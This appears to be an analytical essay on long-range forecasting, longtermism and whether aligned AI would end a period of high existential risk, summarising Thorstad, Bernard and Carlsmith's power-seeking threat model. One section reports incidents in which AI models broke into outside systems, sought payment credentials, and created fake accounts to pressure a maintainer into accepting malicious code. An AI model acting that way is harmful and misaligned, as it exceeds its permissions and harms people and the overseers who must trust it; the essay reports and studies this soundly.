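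Technology forecasts seem to get worse much faster. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes a review by Fye and coworkers in which about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. The longer forecasts did worse even though this rule gave them a wider margin, which was six years for a 20-year forecast and 18 months for a five-year one. However, they may have concerned technologies that were harder to forecast. Bernard compared forecasts within questions to avoid this problem.

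In politics, how quickly forecasts lose accuracy over longer horizons depends on the subject. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on expert political judgement found that accuracy fell for events further in the future. But *Long range subjective probability* (2016) points out that this work did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, because it had no data directly on the question.

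In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following five, ten and 25 years. They chose variables that change slowly so that forecasters would have a fair chance of success. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. A single rate of decline, like the one Bernard extrapolates, is therefore unlikely to fit every subject.

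In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West tested six simple statistical models on ten economic variables, with data from up to 18 countries for each. Some models were reasonably well calibrated at ten and 25 years, meaning that outcomes fell inside the forecast ranges about as often as they should. Lunsford and West could not get well-calibrated forecasts at 50 years. Even a well-calibrated forecast can have a range too wide to be of much help in choosing between two programmes.

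There are almost no forecasts to score at horizons beyond a century. In *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, Tarsney said it was very hard to find accurate, non-trivial predictions over such periods and easy to find notable failures. His main point was that researchers had barely studied the question.

### Effects that last

Forecasts of a programme's effects may be the wrong guide for actions meant to move the world into a lasting state. Tarsney's paper *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* examines the objection that far-future effects are so unpredictable that near-term effects should decide what we do. He considers actions that may move the world into a state that tends to persist, though each year an outside event may cancel the difference the action made. For example, someone might prevent one catastrophe, but a century later another might have the same result the first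 would have had.

If the chance of such an event is one in 1,000 each year, the effect lasts 1,000 years on average; if it is one in a million, the average is a million years. The 1,000-year figure happens to match the total value of a billion-year benefit under Bernard's preferred estimate. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that under some empirical assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

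Bernard accepts that some readers will prefer this approach, but notes that its inputs are much harder to estimate than those of his own. He thinks Webb's model can still cover work on existential risk by treating a slightly better chance of survival as a stream of value over time. The benefit can be represented this way, but RCTs of cash grants and deworming provide little evidence about how quickly the noise in such a stream would grow.

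Bernard returned to the subject with the economist Eva Vivalt in "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). One of the book's four main questions is how much people can predict and control the far future.

*When decay meets stakes*, a forum essay written to complement the chapter, argues that longtermist priorities can still be justified even if forecasting skill declines over longer horizons, for example if the stakes grow with the horizon. It also recommends investing in research and error correction to slow the decline, and choosing actions whose effects don't depend on one model being right.

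The argument from growing stakes is the strongest of these. Under Bernard's preferred estimate, the weight eventually falls in inverse proportion to the horizon, so benefits keep their value if they grow in proportion to it. If the number of people who benefit grew by 1% a year, it would be about 265 times as large after 561 years, which would more than make up for a tenfold discount. But the growth rate is itself a long-range forecast, and it would have to hold for more than ten times the 50-year horizon at which Lunsford and West's models were no longer well calibrated.

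## Whether aligned AI would end a period of high existential risk

Preventing extinction this century is worth much less if humanity is likely to die out in the next one. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) used this point to challenge people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

He starts with a simple model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value and every century carries the same risk of extinction. At a risk of 20% a century, the expected future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth almost 1,000. Suppose an action lowers this century's risk by one percentage point and leaves later risk unchanged:

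value of the action = 0.01 × (value of one century ÷ risk per century)

The action is worth 0.05 centuries of human life if the risk is 20%, and 0.5 centuries if it is 2%. An action that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries at any level of risk. If later centuries are more valuable, these figures rise, but the gap between a high-risk and a low-risk world also widens.

The value of reducing existential risk changes if the time of perils hypothesis is true, meaning that today's high risk later falls to a very low level. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk. He assumes that the risk stays at 20% a century until the dangerous period ends.

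| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(The paper's text gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula gives 16.)

The dangerous period has to be short, because otherwise humanity will probably not survive it. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, great effort to survive makes sense, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway. If the period is short and the future after it is safe, high risk today again strengthens the case for action. For example, if the danger lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.1% a century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about eight times as much when the present risk is 20% a century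 as when it is 2%.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad concluded that adopting the time of perils hypothesis is the only clearly viable way for someone who believes existential risk is high to argue that reducing it is astronomically important. He found several arguments for the hypothesis unconvincing, including the hope that humanity will grow wiser and the prediction that richer societies will spend more on safety. He did not assess the argument that AI would reduce the risk, because he thought it raised too many questions for one paper.

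### The argument from aligned AI

In *Charting the precipice*, Bernard (2023) examined the argument that aligned AI would end a period of high existential risk. This seemed to him the version that existential risk researchers found most compelling. Rethink Priorities published the report in October 2023 as part of a series on whether maximising expected value means putting existential risk first.

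In this version, the main danger now is misaligned AI, AI whose goals conflict with what people want. If people develop and deploy aligned AI instead, it will block misaligned AI, deal with nearly every other existential threat and help civilisation spread beyond Earth. The resulting future would be so long and large that reducing existential risk today is worth far more than any other way of doing good.

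Bernard divides the argument into four main claims and lists 18 premises that it may need:

| Main claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it | 1. Building AI that plans strategically towards goals will become possible and affordable. 2. There will be strong incentives to deploy it. 3. Aligned AI will be much harder to build than misaligned AI. 4. Some misaligned AI will be deployed and seek power. 5. Some of it will permanently disempower humanity. 6. Other risks matter too, but will not certainly kill everyone before aligned AI arrives. |
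| Aligned AI will bring a lasting fall in risk | 7. It can solve the other existential risks. 8. It removes the risk from misaligned AI. 9. It stays aligned indefinitely. 10. Bad actors never control it. 11. There are no unknown dangers. |
| The future will be long and good | 12. Aligned AI will produce a lot of value. 13. Human lives, or those of humanity's descendants, will be good. 14. Animal lives will not be too bad. 15. Digital minds matter morally, and their lives will not be too bad. 16. Humanity will not meet aliens. |
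| Morality gives this future overwhelming weight | 17. The value of the world is a sum, so more good lives make it better. 18. Future lives count for nearly as much as present ones, or at least do not shrink towards zero. |

Bernard calls the premises placeholders and says a reader could reasonably reject some of them and keep the conclusion. The first claim also assumes that people can reduce the risk, but none of the six premises under it covers this. The last two premises are about what makes an outcome good, but deciding what to do also requires a rule for choosing under uncertainty, such as maximising expected value. He left that question to other reports in the series.

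### The danger now

The first five premises come from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070. AI that can plan and understand its strategic position would be useful, so companies would want to deploy it. If alignment is hard, some of those systems will have the wrong goals. Power helps with almost any goal, so some of the misaligned systems will try to get it, and some may get enough to leave humanity permanently powerless.

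Bernard raises doubts at each step. Governments might restrict deployment. Alignment might be easier than it looks, since language models already interpret vague instructions sensibly. A power-seeking system might be like a strong state, with its own interests but unable to overpower everyone else. In a forecasting tournament on existential risk, both subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) thought AI was 10 to 100 times less likely to cause extinction than to cause a catastrophe. So evidence that AI can do serious harm is only weak evidence that it will end humanity's prospects.

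When Bernard wrote, he saw little evidence of power-seeking in public AI models. Anthropic has since described relevant behaviour in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents during security tests, Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them, and they broke into real outside systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. Anthropic judged the models reckless in pursuing their tasks but found no goals beyond those tasks and no attempt to conceal what they did.

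That finding covers only those four cases. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a separate incident in July 2026, in which Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

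In these incidents, models sought money and access in order to complete assigned tasks, which is a small-scale version of what Carlsmith's argument predicts. The fourth premise therefore looks more plausible than it did in 2023. The incidents are much less relevant to the fifth, because no model tried to gain lasting power over anyone.

### Whether the risk would stay low

In the comments on the report, the philosopher Michael Plant objected that 18 premises is a lot for one argument and that the analysis was heavily hedged, and he asked which premises were the least plausible. Bernard replied that he was no expert on the time of perils and had mostly wanted to summarise premises that others seemed to hold. He thought the argument needed only the four main claims, and he was least sure of the second, that aligned AI would bring a lasting fall in risk. He was especially unsure whether AI could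 remove other risks (including misaligned AI), whether it would stay aligned more or less forever, and whether there were no unknown dangers.

Removing other risks is much harder than reducing them. In Thorstad's model, if AI removed 90% of a 20% risk, the remaining 2% a century would still end humanity after about 50 centuries on average. Cutting a tenth of today's risk would then be worth only about 0.8 centuries, even if the dangerous period lasted only two centuries. To reach the 16 centuries in the table, AI would have to remove 99.5% of the risk.

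It is hard to know whether aligned AI could end a period of high existential risk. Bernard sees two ways it could reduce the risk from engineered pandemics. Defensive technology might keep up with offensive technology, though nobody can forecast this with much confidence. Alternatively, AI might stop people from using the weapons, but that could require more surveillance than the public would accept. AI might predict a supervolcanic eruption or soften its effects without being able to prevent it. Wars between great powers may be harder still to address, and AI could make them more likely by speeding up arms races. Developers may also have to limit what an AI can do to keep it aligned, which would make it less able to reduce other risks.

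For an AI system to stay aligned indefinitely, outsiders must never corrupt it, and its goals must not drift away from humanity's as new versions replace old ones. Even a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a fatal lapse comes to about 1% a century, enough by itself to reduce the value of the action from 16 centuries to about 1.5. Bernard cites *AGI and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, on ways of keeping AI aligned over long periods, but he wanted much deeper research on the question.

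Bernard thought the premise about unknown dangers was the least plausible of the group, though he found it hard to say what followed from that. Taken literally, the premise requires people or their AI systems to know about every existential risk and have a plan for it in time, but new technologies could keep creating dangers that nobody has thought of. However, the argument only needs unknown dangers to be very rare or easy to handle once they appear. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at roughly 3% over the next century. That risk would have to fall at least thirtyfold for later existential risk to be as low as 0.1%.

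### Whether survival would be good

The third claim is about what humanity would do once it was safe. An aligned AI might be able to prevent extinction but not settle other planets, or people might agree on preventing extinction but not on expanding into space. Falling birth rates could leave far fewer people than the argument assumes. Factory farming could spread with humanity, and people might exploit digital minds that can suffer.

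Michael St Jules, another commenter, pointed out that alignment work could be very valuable even if the future is not good overall, because it might prevent terrible futures, though he was unsure whether it does so on balance. Bernard replied that he was surprised how rarely people separate extinction, which leaves an empty universe with a value of zero, from futures full of suffering, which could be far worse. He suspected that the term "existential catastrophe" makes the difference easy to miss. He added that the difference matters even more if the capacity for suffering is much greater than the capacity for pleasure.

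The value of preventing extinction depends on how good or bad the future would be. Suppose, for illustration, that if humanity survives, there is a 60% chance of a good future worth 100 and a 40% chance of one full of suffering worth −100. Survival then has an expected value of 20, so preventing extinction is good. If the bad future is worth −200 instead, the expected value of survival is −20. Making the bad future less likely is valuable in both cases. The time of perils argument therefore gives different support to preventing extinction and to improving the future, and Bernard's list of premises does not distinguish between the two.

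St Jules also asked about aliens, whose lives might matter morally and who might use the space humanity would have settled. Bernard agreed that human extinction would be a much smaller loss if aliens with similar values would fill the same space. He said he was uncomfortable having his priorities depend partly on something so "abstract and unknowable".

On the moral premises, Bernard notes that even if a future life counted for only 1% of a present one, the future would still be immensely valuable, provided the discount stayed at that level. If the discount instead compounded at 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now would count for about one 21,000th of a life today. St Jules argued that the premise about adding up value is less restrictive than it seems, because even some views that care only about people who already exist could give enormous weight to survival if medicine might let those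 people live extremely long lives. This argument makes the fourth claim easier to accept, though Bernard's reply in that thread was about suffering and did not address it.

### What the premises imply together

Bernard assigned no probabilities of his own to the premises. In a footnote, he works out what would follow if all 18 were necessary, equally likely and independent. The chance that all are true would be 0.00038% if each had a 50% chance of being true, and 0.56% if each had a 75% chance. For 25%, he gives 0.00000015%, which is about 100 times too high. The correct figure is 0.0000000015%, or one in 69 billion.

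He warns that these numbers "should mean little" to the reader. Splitting an argument into many steps and multiplying their probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely, especially if the steps are not independent. For example, an AI able to solve the other existential risks would probably also be able to stop misaligned AI. If the five premises about a lasting fall in risk were each 50% likely, the chance of all five being true would be about 3% if they were independent, but 50% if they were always either all true or all false.

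Some premises may also be unnecessary. St Jules noted that the argument still works if AI is the only serious existential risk. Bernard agreed, and said he had included the other risks because people who hold the view usually worry about them too. Humanity might also reach safety without AI, perhaps through space settlement or other technologies. Each route adds to the probability that the time of perils will end, but not to the probability that AI will end it.

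The result is very sensitive to these choices. Eighteen independent premises at 90% each give 15%. Using only the four main claims gives 6% at 50% each and 32% at 75% each, though broad claims warrant less confidence than the narrower premises they contain. Bernard concludes that a low credence is reasonable, which seems fair for the strong version he describes. His summary also mentions probabilities below 1%, but the report does not establish a figure that low. A reader asked whether Rethink Priorities would try to estimate the premises, even to within a factor of ten. Bob Fischer, who worked on the series, said the team would be glad to continue but had not committed to it and would need funding.

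### What a low credence means for decisions

For someone who maximises expected value, a low credence in the time of perils reduces the value of the work in proportion, so its importance depends on the size of the future. One action in Thorstad's model is worth 16 centuries if the time of perils is real. A credence of 0.56% adds about 0.09 centuries to the 0.1 that the action would be worth anyway, so the total is not astronomical. If settling space made the same action worth 16 million centuries, even a credence of 0.00038% would leave it worth about 61 centuries. Bernard similarly says that a 10% chance could still put existential risk far ahead of other causes. His other report gives another reason for caution, because noisy estimates of such distant benefits deserve less weight.

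Bernard describes a decision rule as fanatical if it recommends gambles with tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Someone who rejects such gambles should consider the chance that their own action makes the difference, which is smaller than the probability of the time of perils. Suppose a programme lowers the risk of extinction by one in 10,000, and a funder ignores any probability below one in 100,000. If the funder were certain that a safe future would follow, the programme would clear that threshold. If the funder's credence in a safe future were 5%, which is not itself tiny, the chance that the programme secures that future would be one in 200,000, and the funder would ignore it.

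The funder could still support the work for the sake of people alive now and the next few generations. Bernard says that if we count only those people, work on existential risk may be about as cost-effective as work on global health or farmed animals. That would justify some spending on it, but not treating it as overwhelmingly more important than everything else.

In *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a reviewer of the whole series accepted that the premises were unlikely to all be true but was not persuaded to stop prioritising existential risk. He thought the criticism is much weaker if fanaticism is acceptable, and that the alternatives to maximising expected value also have serious problems. Some of these alternatives can favour spending a billion dollars to save one life for certain over almost certainly saving far more lives.

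He also objected that the series dealt mostly with extinction. Preventing extinction once does not stop it from happening later, but other events might lock the world into a better or worse state for a very long time. His examples were which country first develops very powerful AI, and how well people treat digital minds when they first create them. Arvo Muñoz Morán, who wrote another report in the series, replied that looking for interventions with such lasting effects was among the most promising next steps.

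This objection applies less to Bernard's report, which counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The reviewer conceded that a better state would be worth little if humanity soon died out, although digital minds might outlive it. If a powerful AI maintains the better state, the reviewer's proposal also depends on one of the premises Bernard was least sure of, that the AI will keep its values for as long as the benefit is supposed to last.
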